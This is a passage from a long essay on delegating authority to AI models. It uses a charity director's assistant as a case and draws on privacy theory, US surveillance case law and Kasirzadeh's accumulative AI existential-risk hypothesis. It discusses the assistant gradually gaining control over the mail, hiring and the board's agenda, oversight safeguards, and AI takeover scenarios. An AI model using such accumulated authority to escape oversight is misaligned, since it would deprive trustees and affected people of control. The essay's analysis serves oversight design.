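The comparison is also incomplete, because Walzer worried about some people ruling others, whereas an AI assistant holds no share of society's goods and gains nothing by drafting an agenda. Any gain would go to the director, whose own tool now prepares the meetings where others are supposed to question her, or to the company that operates the assistant. Knoll criticizes Walzer for relying on political power to guard the boundaries between spheres without explaining what keeps the people who hold that power from crossing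 them. At the charity, the director likewise decides where the assistant's authority ends, and the board that should check her decision relies on the assistant for its agenda.

### Five parameters for authority

Nissenbaum's parameters need only small changes to describe a grant. The wording below is adapted for this comparison and is not hers. Others have also wanted to extend her theory, including the philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill, who in 2022 proposed it as a general tool for evaluating technological change.

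| Flow of information | Grant of authority | The board's agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who grants | The director |
| Recipient | Who holds | The assistant |
| Subject | Who is affected | The trustees, the staff and the people the charity helps |
| Type of information | What kind of decision | Which matters the board will discuss |
| Transmission principle | On what conditions | The director reads the draft before it goes out |

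The entry for the kind of decision shows where clerical help becomes governance. An assistant that types a list the director dictates, or collects the items people have sent in, is doing clerical work. An assistant that picks eight of 20 items is deciding what the board will supervise. The words "draft the agenda" cover all three tasks, so the kind of decision can change without any change in the grant.

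The director may also not have been the right person to make this grant. In many charities, the board chair sets the agenda with the director's help, so the director may have given away something that partly belonged to the trustees, like a friend who passes on a secret. The condition in the last row is also weak, because reading a draft agenda shows her what is on it but not what is missing.

The holder of a grant can also change without a new grant. When a company replaces the model behind an assistant, a different system takes over the mail, the invoices and the agenda, perhaps overnight and under the same name. Nissenbaum's theory has a similar difficulty, because a company that could not have obtained certain data directly may get it by buying the firm that holds it. This is partly why she is inclined to add a sixth parameter, how people use the information. For authority, the simplest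 fix is to treat a new model as a new holder and ask the director to confirm the grants.

The last grant departs from the established norm that the people who supervise the director have a say in what they discuss. The final step of the evaluation is to weigh the interests, values and purposes involved. The director saves perhaps an afternoon per meeting. The trustees may lose the chance to hear about a problem, and if they do, much of the harm will fall on the people who depend on the charity. The purpose of the board counts against letting the assistant choose the items, though not against letting it help. The assistant could send the chair every matter raised since the last meeting and leave the choice to her, while staff and trustees sent her their own items directly. The director would still save most of the time. Nissenbaum recommends the same sort of adjustment for data, since changing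 one parameter is often enough to make a practice acceptable.

### Should the norms of hiring govern the mail?

The food chain has a counterpart in derived control, where small grants of authority together settle a larger decision that nobody delegated. When permissions to sort mail and book meetings together settle a hiring decision, the norms of hiring apply, even though each task is clerical and it would be convenient to treat the result as clerical too. Applicants expect somebody to consider every application by the same criteria and to answer for the result.

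If those norms always applied to every task that affects hiring, the director couldn't delegate anything, since almost any small job contributes to something important. One way to decide where they apply is to measure how much each grant of authority narrowed the field. The charity went from 60 applicants to one, which takes 5.9 halvings. The assistant's filing of six applications as routine mail accounts for 0.15 of these, or under 3%. Its choice of four candidates from the other 54 accounts for 3.75, or 64%, and the interview times that made one candidate withdraw account for 0.42, or 7%. By this measure, the norms of hiring should apply strictly to the shortlist and hardly at all to the mail.

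However, for the six applicants whose letters went into the wrong folder, sorting the mail decided the outcome. A grant can have little influence on who gets the job and still leave someone without any consideration. This is a separate reason to apply a norm from the larger decision to the smaller task. A modest condition could be that, while a job is open, the assistant puts every letter that might be an application in a folder that the director reads herself. Like the proposed fertiliser rule, this condition restricts an ordinary activity only where it affects something more important.

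Software permissions resemble data primitives such as location coordinates, in that people struggle to judge what they allow. Most people have a fair idea of what a secretary may do with a letter, but few know what should follow from "read and write access to the mailbox" or "use of the browser". Nissenbaum reports that people are better at judging the sharing of their location when a survey mentions a hospital or a shopping centre than when it mentions coordinates. Companies could likewise describe an agent's permissions by the decisions they allow. "Can turn away job applicants by misfiling their letters" is awkward wording for a settings page, but it would let the director know what she was agreeing to.

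### Different judges, different answers

Critics have complained since Walzer's time that norms of this kind are too uncertain to settle disputes. Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, reviewed *Spheres of Justice* in The New York Review of Books and argued that people who debate what justice requires have no shared understanding to consult. Americans pay for some medical care for the poor, but much less than the middle class buys for itself, which leaves unclear whether medicine belongs to the sphere of need or to the market. Walzer replied in the same publication that one has to discover the spheres by investigating and interpreting a particular society, and that their boundaries can change.

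The sociologist James Rule made a similar objection to contextual integrity in 2019, arguing that conscientious analysts could apply it to the same facts and reach different conclusions. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, an October 2025 law article by Diamantis, quotes Rule and imagines a neutral judge who has to use the theory in court. She must first decide what the setting is, then weigh freedom, efficiency, security, democracy and other values with no ranking among them. Nissenbaum has compared searching on Google to doing research in a library, where the staff keep readers' records confidential. But Diamantis points out that his local library asked to see his driving licence before issuing a card, and that giving a false identity would have been a crime. By the same comparison, Google might be entitled to demand identification before every search.

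Companies may define the setting to suit themselves, as *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015) shows. In 2012 the White House proposed that companies respect the context in which consumers provide data. Companies welcomed this, and several used "context" to mean their own platform or business model. Google, for instance, wrote that new services bring rapid shifts in what consumers expect. Nissenbaum answers that only a social domain, such as health or education, should count as a context. This excludes the most self-serving definitions, but it doesn't settle whether a search engine belongs to the domain of research or commerce.

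This uncertainty is in one way worse for AI authority, because the verdict largely depends on which existing role the AI is compared to. The charity's assistant resembles a spam filter, a secretary and a deputy director. A spam filter may discard a letter without mentioning it, a secretary may not, and a deputy may make decisions but has to answer for them to the board. The uncertainty is milder in another way, because organisations often write down who may decide what, in constitutions, job descriptions and spending limits, whereas norms about gossip or shopping carts are mostly unwritten. A trustee may be able to look up whether the director is allowed to delegate the board's agenda, but someone who gives a personal agent full access to her email and bank account has no such document to consult.

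### When there are no norms to compare

Prégent (2025) states a second objection in the title of *Why you should not use CI to evaluate socially disruptive technology*. According to Diamantis, Prégent also thinks the theory is ambiguous enough for an ill-intentioned person to manipulate the result. In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, van de Poel (2022) responds to O'Neill's proposal with the related worry that a method that starts from existing norms may be too conservative when technology creates new kinds of moral problems.

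Nissenbaum accepts part of this. She writes that many data practices now have no reasonable precursor, and that an evaluator can skip the comparison and directly assess interests, values and purposes. That keeps the theory usable but removes its presumption in favour of established norms. A defender of the status quo then has no initial advantage over a company with a new product, and the two argue about values that Rule and Diamantis think are too vague to decide anything.

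Personal agents are a case of this kind because settled norms for them barely exist. Research so far has mostly tested whether AI models respect people's existing norms about information. *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?* (Mireshghallah, 2025) describes a live demonstration in December 2024 in which OpenAI's ChatGPT wrote an email for a gift exchange. The email asked everyone to keep the gifts secret but listed who was giving what. On a test built around contextual integrity, the now outdated GPT-4 revealed secrets 22% of the time, and in half of those cases it had acknowledged that the information was private. A different test, which used invented user profiles, is more useful for understanding accumulated authority. Leakage rose from zero to 20% over 50 queries, so a user who tried such a system only once or twice might see no problem.

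A new technology can also leave an old injustice in place without breaking a norm. Van de Poel suspects that contextual integrity would miss such cases, and the treatment of the charity's rejected applicants may be an example. Many employers never explained their rejections, so an assistant that gives no reasons doesn't break with custom. An evaluator could find fault with it only in the later stages of Nissenbaum's evaluation, and might never reach them after seeing no departure from custom.

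### Norms that move a little at a time

Diamantis's main argument is that contextual integrity would gradually weaken privacy if courts adopted it, even if judges were fair. Complicated standards favour whoever can pay for lawyers and experts. Companies also take a consistent position across many lawsuits, while the people who sue them are scattered and want different things. And companies design the products, so they shape the setting before any dispute begins.

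Mistakes would then accumulate in companies' favor. A company can change a detail and try again after a judge wrongly forbids a practice, but if a judge wrongly permits one, people get used to it and it becomes part of the norm by which the next judge measures a violation. A company could also avoid court by changing its practices too slowly for anyone to notice. Diamantis quotes Nissenbaum's admission, in her 2010 book, that the theory seems to offer "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice".

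These are predictions about courts that have not adopted the theory, and Diamantis concedes that every rival may be worse. The point about lawyers matters less inside a charity, where trustees could use the five parameters without a lawsuit. The point about slow change matters more, because grants of authority also arrive gradually. Suppose the director accepts any grant that takes over no more than a tenth of the decisions she still makes. After eight grants of a full tenth, she makes 0.9⁸, or 43%, of the decisions she once made, though no single step looked large compared with the one before. Wrongly refusing a grant is also easier to reverse than wrongly accepting one. She can reconsider a refusal next month, and the software may well prompt her again, but once she accepts a grant, her staff forget how to do the work.

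She can correct for this by comparing every proposed grant with the arrangement before the first one. If she had resolved to keep at least two thirds of her original decisions, she would have stopped at the fourth grant, which would have left her with 66%. Counting decisions is crude, since some matter far more than others, but comparing against a fixed starting point would help with any measure. Crossing the limit should prompt a review rather than an automatic refusal, because the old arrangement may have been bad if, for example, the charity used to take six weeks to answer a letter.

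Diamantis also suggests banning a few practices, such as facial recognition in public places, even if people have become used to them, but doubts that the result would still count as contextual integrity. Such bans seem worth adopting for AI authority even if that doubt is correct. The trustees could decide that no assistant will ever set the board's agenda, and apply that rule without first agreeing whether the assistant is more like a secretary or a deputy. The rule would bind them even in a year when the assistant would have drafted a better agenda than anyone at the charity.

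## The mosaic theory: deciding when the total has gone too far

A rule can bar assistants from one kind of decision, such as setting the board's agenda, or it can limit a total, such as the number of her original decisions the director may give up. American judges have had to choose between these two kinds of rule in cases about how far the police may track people without a warrant. The length of tracking at issue fell from 28 days in the first case, in 2010, to two hours in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

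The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police normally need a warrant from a judge, who must find a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. If a police action isn't a search, the amendment doesn't apply. Since *Katz v. United States*, a 1967 case about a bugged phone booth, the Supreme Court has treated an act as a search if it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

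Driving on public roads used to fall outside this protection. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police used a hidden radio beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Court found no search, because anyone along the route could have seen the car. By that reasoning, a month of driving is just many unprotected trips. Supporters of the mosaic theory disagree, holding that many acts of information gathering can together be a search even when no single act is.

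### Twenty-eight days in a Jeep

Antoine Jones owned a nightclub in Washington, D.C., and the police suspected him of dealing cocaine. In 2005 they attached a GPS tracker to his Jeep, a day after their warrant expired and outside the district it covered. The tracker recorded the Jeep's position around the clock for 28 days and produced more than 2,000 pages of data. In 2010 a federal appeals court overturned Jones's conviction in *United States v. Maynard*, named after his co-defendant.

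Judge Douglas Ginsburg reasoned that people don't actually expose a month of their movements to the public, because the chance that a stranger will watch all of them is practically zero. He also reasoned that they don't expose the month by exposing each trip, because the whole reveals more than the trips do separately. Someone who knows everywhere a man drives can work out whether he goes to church every week, drinks heavily or is unfaithful to his wife. One visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but that visit and a trip to a baby shop a few weeks later together reveal much more. Ginsburg cited *Reporters Committee*, the case about the FBI's rap sheets, in support.

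The Supreme Court upheld the result unanimously in *United States v. Jones* (2012), but the majority relied on the police having trespassed on the Jeep. Five justices went further in separate opinions. Samuel Alito, writing for four of them, accepted short periods of tracking on public streets but not long ones, at least for most offences. Following a car for weeks used to take so many officers that the police hardly ever did it, and people had come to rely on that. Alito did not say when the tracking of Jones became a search, because it had "surely" become one before the fourth week. Sonia Sotomayor worried about short periods too, since even a single trip to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic is private.

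Antonin Scalia, who wrote for the majority, asked why four weeks of tracking was too long, and why only for most offences. He also asked how Alito would treat two days of tracking a suspected seller of stolen electronics, or six months of tracking a suspected terrorist.

### Kerr's questions

The legal scholar Orin Kerr developed this doubt into a systematic critique in an article published the same year. Courts had always judged police conduct one step at a time. Under the mosaic theory, they have to judge a collection of steps, and someone has to decide which steps to include.

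Kerr asked how long the police may watch someone before the surveillance as a whole becomes a search, and which methods count towards the total. If GPS tracking counts, it is unclear whether street cameras, phone records or an officer on foot do too, and whether a week of one adds to a week of another. It is also unclear which acts a court should group together if the police track a suspect for a week, stop for a month and start again, or if two agencies each do half the tracking. Even if a court decided that the search began on the tenth day, it is uncertain whether a judge should exclude all the evidence or only what the police gathered afterwards.

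Kerr concluded that courts should reject the theory. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Accessing Google Location History Records Is Not a Search* (2024), he wrote that he still thought it neither coherent nor workable and noted that lower courts remained divided. He argues that officers can't follow a rule, and judges can't apply it consistently, if nobody can say what to count. This doesn't refute Ginsburg's observation that a month of trips reveals more than a single trip does.

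### Seven days of phone records

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating robberies of Radio Shack stores had ordered two phone companies to hand over records of the cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to. One company supplied 127 days of records, with an average of 101 locations a day. The order to the other company covered seven days.

The Court held, five to four, that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. People carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters, where cars cannot go. The police can also look up anyone's past movements, even if they didn't suspect the person at the time. The majority left open whether obtaining fewer than seven days would also be a search. Anthony Kennedy, in dissent, called this an arbitrary six-day cutoff. The seven-day figure came from the wording of a court order, not from any study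 of what a week of movements reveals.

### Two hours in Virginia

On May 20, 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Security cameras showed him apparently talking on a cell phone, but the police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about the phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. At the time, Google held location data for more than 500 million people who had switched on Location History, a service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres.

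Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 phones that had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. Officers chose nine of them and received two hours of their movements, including movements outside the area. They then chose three and received the owners' names. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

A panel of the federal appeals court applied the mosaic theory, which had protected Jones from 28 days of tracking, and found that two hours of tracking Chatrie was not a search. Two hours of data might show that someone went to an apartment, a doctor's office and a gym. It wouldn't show whether he went to the apartment to have an affair, drink coffee with a friend or buy a couch, or whether he was just driving his wife to the doctor, and one outing wouldn't reveal his habits.

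The Supreme Court ruled six to three on June 29, 2026, that the police had conducted a search. Elena Kagan, who had joined Alito's opinion in *Jones*, wrote for the majority. She first answered that two hours can be very revealing, especially when the police choose the place. They could ask who attended a political rally or a gun show, or who visited a criminal defence lawyer.

Her broader answer was that Fourth Amendment protection has never begun "only once an intrusion 'goes too far'". She took the phrase "goes too far" from a 1922 case on when regulating property amounts to confiscating it, a question the law does decide by a threshold. But an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has searched the house, and in *Katz* recording just 18 minutes of conversation was a search. Officers also can't know in advance what they will find, so whether they are searching can't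 depend on the results.

She added in a footnote that a threshold would be unworkable. If the limit were six hours, could an officer request data from 6 a.m. to noon, and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.? If state and federal officers were investigating the same crime, would each get six hours? Kerr had asked similar questions, but the Court used them to reach a conclusion he opposed. He had agreed with the panel that there was no search, and his *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026) supported the government before the Supreme Court.

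The majority still kept the idea of accumulation. Kagan wrote that a two-hour limit offers little comfort when officials can select those hours from "an all-encompassing database". Under *Chatrie*, a judge asks how much the police could have taken, rather than how much they took, as the mosaic theory would require. Accumulation explains why phone location needs protection as a category, but the size of a particular request no longer matters.

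The ruling may have no practical effect on Chatrie. The justices left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid, and judges usually admit evidence that police gathered in good-faith reliance on a warrant, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Google moved Location History onto users' devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants, but other apps still collect similar data.

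### Alito's dissent

Alito, whose opinion in *Jones* had done the most to bring the theory into the Supreme Court, dissented. He argued that the majority had discarded all the limits *Carpenter* relied on: how long a period the phone records covered, how completely they tracked the suspect, and how little choice he had about creating them. In this case the police had asked for two hours of data from around a public place, and Chatrie had agreed to let Google collect his data. Under the third-party doctrine, which dates from the 1970s, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business.

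He conceded that it is hard to decide where to set a time limit, but argued that it is also hard to decide what belongs in a category. Card payments can reveal which church someone gives money to and whether they have seen a psychiatrist, yet the police can still get bank records without a warrant. Alito asked whether the police now need a warrant for Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments, and wondered how to classify location data from Apple Pay. A single company may offer phone plans, maps, payments and shopping, and has good reason to combine what it learns from each.

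This is a fair criticism, though the two kinds of uncertainty differ in practice. An officer who asks Google for a phone's location knows which category the request belongs to, but couldn't know whether a court would eventually consider five hours too many. The larger problem with protecting a category is that police may learn as much by combining data outside it, such as a suspect's card payments, searches and purchases.

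### Whether the theory survives

*Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, a commentary by the law firm Stevens & Lee, suggests that the decision may be the practical end of the mosaic theory, since a court that treats two hours of surveillance as a search has little left to aggregate. Solove, writing for TeachPrivacy (2026), likewise concluded that the length of surveillance no longer determines whether it is a search. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* reads the ruling more narrowly, as a modest extension of *Carpenter* that removes its time limit.

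Later cases about licence plate cameras support the narrower reading. The company Flock runs a national network of these cameras, and police can search it for past sightings of a car. On October 1, 2026, Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma excluded evidence from such a search. A deputy had looked up Melisa Kyle's car mainly because it had a California plate, and found about 50 sightings in several states over a month. *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Hill relied repeatedly on *Chatrie*. But she also wrote that the cameras become a constitutional problem when police can catalogue someone's whereabouts "over an extended period of time", which is mosaic reasoning.

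In November, Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, found *Hill* unpersuasive. He held that each reading is only a snapshot of a car on a public road (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). Other judges had disagreed about this before *Chatrie*. One in Virginia rejected the mosaic theory outright in a Flock case (Hurston, 2024, *'Mosaic theory' rejected*). The legal scholar Tokson reads the recent cases as going against the cameras (2026, *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*), while Flock expects higher courts to overturn *Hill*.

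The total no longer matters for phone location, because every request is a search. At least some judges still consider it for kinds of surveillance that no category rule covers.

### Harmless documents

The US government used the same argument long before defendants did. Since the 1970s, federal agencies have refused to release documents that are harmless on their own, arguing that a foreign spy might combine them with others. Ginsburg took the mosaic comparison from the court cases over those refusals.

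David Pozen, a legal scholar, examined this use of the argument in a 2005 *Yale Law Journal* article. After the September 11 attacks, the Justice Department refused to name hundreds of people it had detained. It argued that a full list might help terrorists work out how the investigation was proceeding, and in 2003 an appeals court accepted this by two votes to one. The detainees' families and the press could not test the claim, because only the government knew what the list might reveal.

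Pozen objected that such claims are almost impossible to refute. Nobody can prove that no enemy holds the missing piece, so the argument can justify withholding nearly any document, even one that is harmless on its own. Judges who defer to it let officials keep whatever they like secret. Pozen accepted that intelligence agencies assemble pictures from fragments, but wanted courts to require a specific and plausible account of how a particular document could do damage.

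Opponents of AI assistants could misuse the argument in the same way. A trustee could object to letting the charity's assistant renew a magazine subscription because nobody knows what that permission might one day combine with. Pozen's remedy also works here, so the trustee should have to name the other permission and describe what the two could do together. The trustee could do this for sorting the mail and approving invoices, which together let the duplicate bills go unnoticed, but not for renewing subscriptions and shortlisting job applicants.

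People who must specify which combinations of grants would do harm will sometimes fail to foresee one. A general limit on the total guards against that, but it also restricts some harmless grants.

### Two rules for eight grants

A threshold rule applies safeguards once accumulated authority passes some level, while a category rule applies them in full to any grant of a certain kind, however small. The safeguards might be the board's written approval, a log that the assistant can't alter, and a quarterly check by someone outside the office.

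Setting a threshold requires measuring authority, which has no natural unit. Suppose the trustees rate each grant of authority from 1 to 4 by how much damage they think it could do, and require safeguards for everything the assistant holds once the total reaches 10. Under the alternative rule, they require safeguards for any grant that involves spending money, choosing staff or deciding what the board sees.

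| Grant | Points | Running total | Protected category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the mail | 2 | 2 | None |
| Draft replies | 2 | 4 | None |
| Book meetings | 1 | 5 | None |
| Summarise the news | 1 | 6 | None |
| Renew subscriptions | 1 | 7 | Money |
| Approve invoices under $200 | 3 | 10 | Money |
| Shortlist job applicants | 4 | 14 | Staff |
| Draft the board's agenda | 4 | 18 | Oversight |

The threshold rule takes effect at the sixth grant, and from then on the safeguards cover the mail as well as the invoices. This apparently good result depends on both the order of the grants and the ratings. If the director had granted the mail and the invoices first, the total would have been 5, and the charity could have gone on paying the duplicate bill without any safeguards. If the trustees had given the invoices 2 points, the total after six grants would have been 9, and the safeguards would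 not have applied until the assistant was about to start shortlisting applicants.

Kerr's questions apply here too. The director could give the shortlisting to a second assistant, whose total would start from zero even if both assistants ran on the same AI model. She could describe the first three grants as one grant, "handle correspondence", and rate it 3 instead of 5. If she suspends a grant for the summer, the trustees have to decide whether its points still count.

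The category rule works regardless of the order in which grants are made. Drafting the agenda would get full safeguards even if it were the assistant's only task. The rule is excessive for subscriptions, since it requires the board's written approval and a quarterly check for a $12 magazine. More seriously, it never covers the mail. The assistant could file six job applications as routine letters, as in the earlier example, while every safeguard on hiring worked perfectly. The mail is the charity's equivalent of Alito's bank records, because it gives the assistant much of the same influence from outside the protected categories. Clerical grants would also never trigger the rule, even if the director made 50 of them.

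Kagan's reason for protecting phone location suggests a better way to choose the categories. She looked at how much the police could reach, not at how much they had asked for. By that standard the charity should begin with the mail, because handling it gives the assistant a part in anything that arrives by letter, even though it sounds like the most minor task on the list. The trustees could require safeguards for every grant of authority through which a whole stream of the charity's business passes, which would include the mail, the applications and the agenda. For the subscriptions and small invoices, a monthly cap at the bank would be enough.

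The reasoning in *Chatrie* applies imperfectly to authority because it depends partly on a location database's reach into the past. Police can use the database to reconstruct a day that was over before they suspected anyone, and a person can't protect movements that a company has already recorded. An assistant that starts sorting the mail today can only misfile letters from now on, so the charity has some time to introduce safeguards after granting it authority.

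Threshold rules, however, suit the charity better than they suit a court. A judge usually decides years later whether the police went too far, and an officer couldn't have known the answer on the day. The trustees can publish their points in advance and add them up before each new grant. An arbitrary number does little harm when everybody knows it beforehand, as with a speed limit. Alito similarly suggested in *Jones* that legislatures are better placed than judges to draw detailed lines about tracking. Publishing the number answers Kerr's question about how much is too much, but it doesn't settle which grants to count together.

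The trustees could also use both rules, putting safeguards on any grant that covers a whole stream of business and reviewing everything once the total reaches 10. The threshold would then catch a build-up of clerical tasks, and the category rule would catch the mail on the first day. For a small charity, the main burden would be the trustees' time.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

The charity's trustees can set their threshold at whatever number they choose. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has described a threshold that would exist even if nobody had chosen it. Her paper, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, concerns risks of human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation.

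Most writing on such risks assumes what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, in which a very capable AI system causes the catastrophe through a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover. She contrasts this with an accumulative hypothesis, in which AI causes many smaller disruptions, none of them close to catastrophic, that interact and gradually weaken society's ability to recover. Once these disruptions pass a critical threshold, a shock that a more resilient society would have survived causes irreversible collapse.

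Her scenario combines manipulation, insecure computer systems, mass surveillance, economic disruption and the erosion of rights. How these problems interact matters more than how many there are. For example, fake videos may lead people to distrust official announcements. If a cyberattack then cuts off the electricity, fewer people believe the emergency instructions, so the attack does more damage than it would have alone. This effect is superadditive, like the one between the charity's mail and its invoices.

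In Kasirzadeh's account, as in gradual disempowerment, no single step looks alarming. But her account ends with a society that becomes fragile and then breaks, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence in a world that may go on running smoothly. Her argument also covers harms unrelated to delegated decisions, such as fake videos, so accumulated authority could be at most one contributor to the breakdown.

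Category rules work badly for this kind of risk, because a government that regulates only the most dangerous AI systems would let every smaller disruption through, just as the charity's category rule lets every clerical grant through. A threshold rule fits the hypothesis better, but nobody knows where the threshold is. Kasirzadeh describes a scenario and analyzes how its parts could interact, but provides no measurement. Pozen's warning also applies, because almost any AI product might add some small disruption to the total, and someone could use that to justify banning any of them. Supporters of the hypothesis can avoid this by naming particular interactions, as in the example of the fake videos and the power cut.

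### Recognising a threshold in advance

Judges have found it hard to say when licence plate cameras will become too intrusive. In January 2026, Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for the city in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), but warned that the balance could shift as cameras become more numerous and capable. On whether they were already too intrusive, he said that "at least in Norfolk, Virginia, the answer is: not today" (WHRO, 2026). Lewis in Alabama added that a court may not speculate about what Flock will be able to do in future.

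That restraint is proper in a judge, who has to decide the case at hand. But it means a court can't find that the cameras have passed the threshold until they already have. Each new camera adds little to the network the last judge approved, so judges can reasonably keep answering "not today" for a long time.

A critical threshold like Kasirzadeh's is harder still, because trouble may stay mild until shortly before it. A simple model, which is not hers, shows why. Suppose each mistake an AI system makes causes c further mistakes on average, each of those causes c more, and so on. If c is below 1, the expected total is

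1 + c + c² + c³ + … = 1/(1 − c).

Now suppose each new grant raises c by 0.1, because it gives mistakes one more place to spread. After five grants, an average mistake leads to two mistakes in total, counting itself. After eight grants the total is five, and after nine it is ten. The tenth grant is the same size as the others, but it raises c to 1, where the formula no longer gives a finite answer and the expected damage has no limit unless somebody intervenes.

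In the model, the average chain of mistakes doubles in length from five to ten between the eighth grant and the ninth. This is a warning, but it comes late and is hard to detect. If the number of further mistakes follows a Poisson distribution, chain lengths after nine grants have a standard deviation of 30. If a director traced nine chains, the standard error of their average would be 10, as large as the figure she was trying to estimate. She would need about a hundred chains to distinguish an average of ten from an average of five with much confidence, and a small charity may not have that many before the tenth grant.

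Ecologists look for a related sign in lakes and fisheries. Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued in 2009 that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. The charity could record how long each mistake takes to correct, and treat a steady rise as a reason to stop making grants. This method wouldn't detect every danger, since a large enough shock can break a system that was recovering well from small ones. Whole societies are harder to monitor than lakes, because the disruptions differ in kind and researchers have no earlier AI-driven collapses to learn from.

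Unlike Lewis, the trustees are free to speculate about the future. If they suspect that serious trouble begins between the eighth and twelfth grants, they can require a review at the fifth and accept that some of the grants they delay would have been harmless.

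## Consent given one piece at a time

Until the trustees hold such a review, the main check on the assistant is the director's consent, which she gives to one grant at a time. Privacy law has relied on this kind of consent since the 1970s. Solove calls the approach privacy self-management in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2012; published in the *Harvard Law Review*, 2013). The law gives people rights to learn what companies collect about them, to see it, and to agree or refuse, then leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits. It takes hardly any position on which uses of data are good or bad, so a person's consent makes almost any use legitimate.

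Solove thinks consent can protect privacy only to a limited extent. His article, also published in Spanish as *La autogestión de la privacidad y el dilema del consentimiento* (2013), distinguishes cognitive failures, caused by how people make decisions, from structural failures, caused by splitting one large decision into thousands of small ones.

### What perfect information would fix

The cognitive failures are better known. In a 2006 survey, only 20% of people said they read privacy notices most of the time. In another survey, 64% didn't know that a supermarket may sell records of what they buy, and 75% wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy couldn't share their information. People who read a notice often can't judge the consequences of giving up their data, and they take more risks when they feel in control, whether or not they are. Solove argues that shorter notices help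 little because these consequences are complicated and a notice short enough to read leaves most of them out.

If an honest expert explained each request perfectly to every internet user, that would fix the cognitive failures, but users would still run out of time. Solove compares the user to a student whose five or six teachers each assign a reasonable amount of reading for the same evening. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that reading the privacy policy of every website they visited in a year would cost Americans about $781 billion in lost productivity. An AI system could now read the policies, but a user who also let it decide whether to accept them would be making one more grant of authority.

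The expert also couldn't foresee how companies would later combine the data. In Solove's example, someone reveals 50,000 facts about herself over ten years without harm. She then reveals one more, equally dull fact, and a new algorithm combines it with things she disclosed long ago to infer something damaging. The last fact forms 50,000 new pairs with the earlier ones, and about 1.25 billion new groups of three. A perfect description of the request would not have warned her, because the danger lay in other facts and in an algorithm that didn't exist when she disclosed most of them. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), Nissenbaum found the same flaw in consent, which assumes that people can understand every relevant fact when they make a deal with a single company.

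People could partly avoid this problem by deciding how much to share in total, for instance by letting no more than five companies know their location. Consent forms don't offer that choice, because each form covers only one company's request.

### The consent dilemma

If people can't manage their own privacy, lawmakers could decide for them. But Solove points out that this takes away even more of their freedom to choose, a problem he calls the consent dilemma. He imagines a woman with bulimia who wants to publish her medical history. Employers may read it and turn her down, but writing it may also help her, comfort other patients and start her career as an author. A law that stopped her would restrict her autonomy in order to protect it. Privacy laws could also override the choices of people who like targeted advertising.

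The law lets adults smoke, play football and mine coal, and it usually overrides consent only when the harm clearly outweighs the benefit. For many uses of data, it doesn't. Some lead to better medical treatments, and others pay for websites that people read for free.

Solove once hoped that rules requiring companies to get explicit consent would help, but he came to expect them to fail because a company can refuse service to anyone who says no. Apple's iTunes Store agreement often ran to more than 50 screens on an iPhone, and customers who wanted apps had to accept it. Corren (2023) argues in *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets* that consent moves several burdens from firms to individuals while appearing to empower them. Individuals have to find the information, make the decision and often bear the loss if it turns out badly. On this view, requiring more consent may give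 people more work without protecting them any better.

The charity's trustees face a similar dilemma. They could forbid most of the director's grants of authority to the assistant, but she would lose the hours it saves her, and she probably knows better than they do which tasks the office can spare.

### When other people's consent is enough

Even a perfect decision about your own data may not protect you if other people decide differently. When a few people disclose a hidden trait along with some visible ones, a company can learn which visible traits go with the hidden one and use them to infer it in everyone else. Solon Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the tyranny of the minority in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (2014).

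Their example is the American retailer Target. A small share of its customers had told the company they were pregnant by signing up to its baby shower registry. Analysts found what was distinctive about these women's purchases and searched for the same pattern in other customers' records. A pregnant woman who had avoided the registry still received a high pregnancy score if she shopped like the women who had used it.

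Barocas and Nissenbaum add that a refusal matters less as the people who consent come closer to a representative sample. Suppose, for example, that everyone in a group has the same taste, and each person's data reveals it with a random error of standard deviation σ. A company with data from N people can estimate the taste with a standard error of σ/√N. If one of 10,000 people refuses, the standard error rises by only 0.005%, so the company still knows her taste almost as precisely. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) contrasts this case with one where people's tastes are independent. Other people's data then reveals nothing about her by itself, so her refusal protects her. Most real traits fall between these two cases.

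Economists call the effect of one person's disclosure on others a data externality, because neither party to the deal has to pay for it. *Data Trading with a Monopoly Social Network* (2020) describes a platform that wants data about two very similar users. Suppose the platform values what it learns about each user at 1. The first user values her privacy at ½, so she sells. Her data reveals nearly everything about the second user, who has little left to protect and will sell for almost nothing. But the second user's data also reveals information about the first, so the first user can't charge much either.

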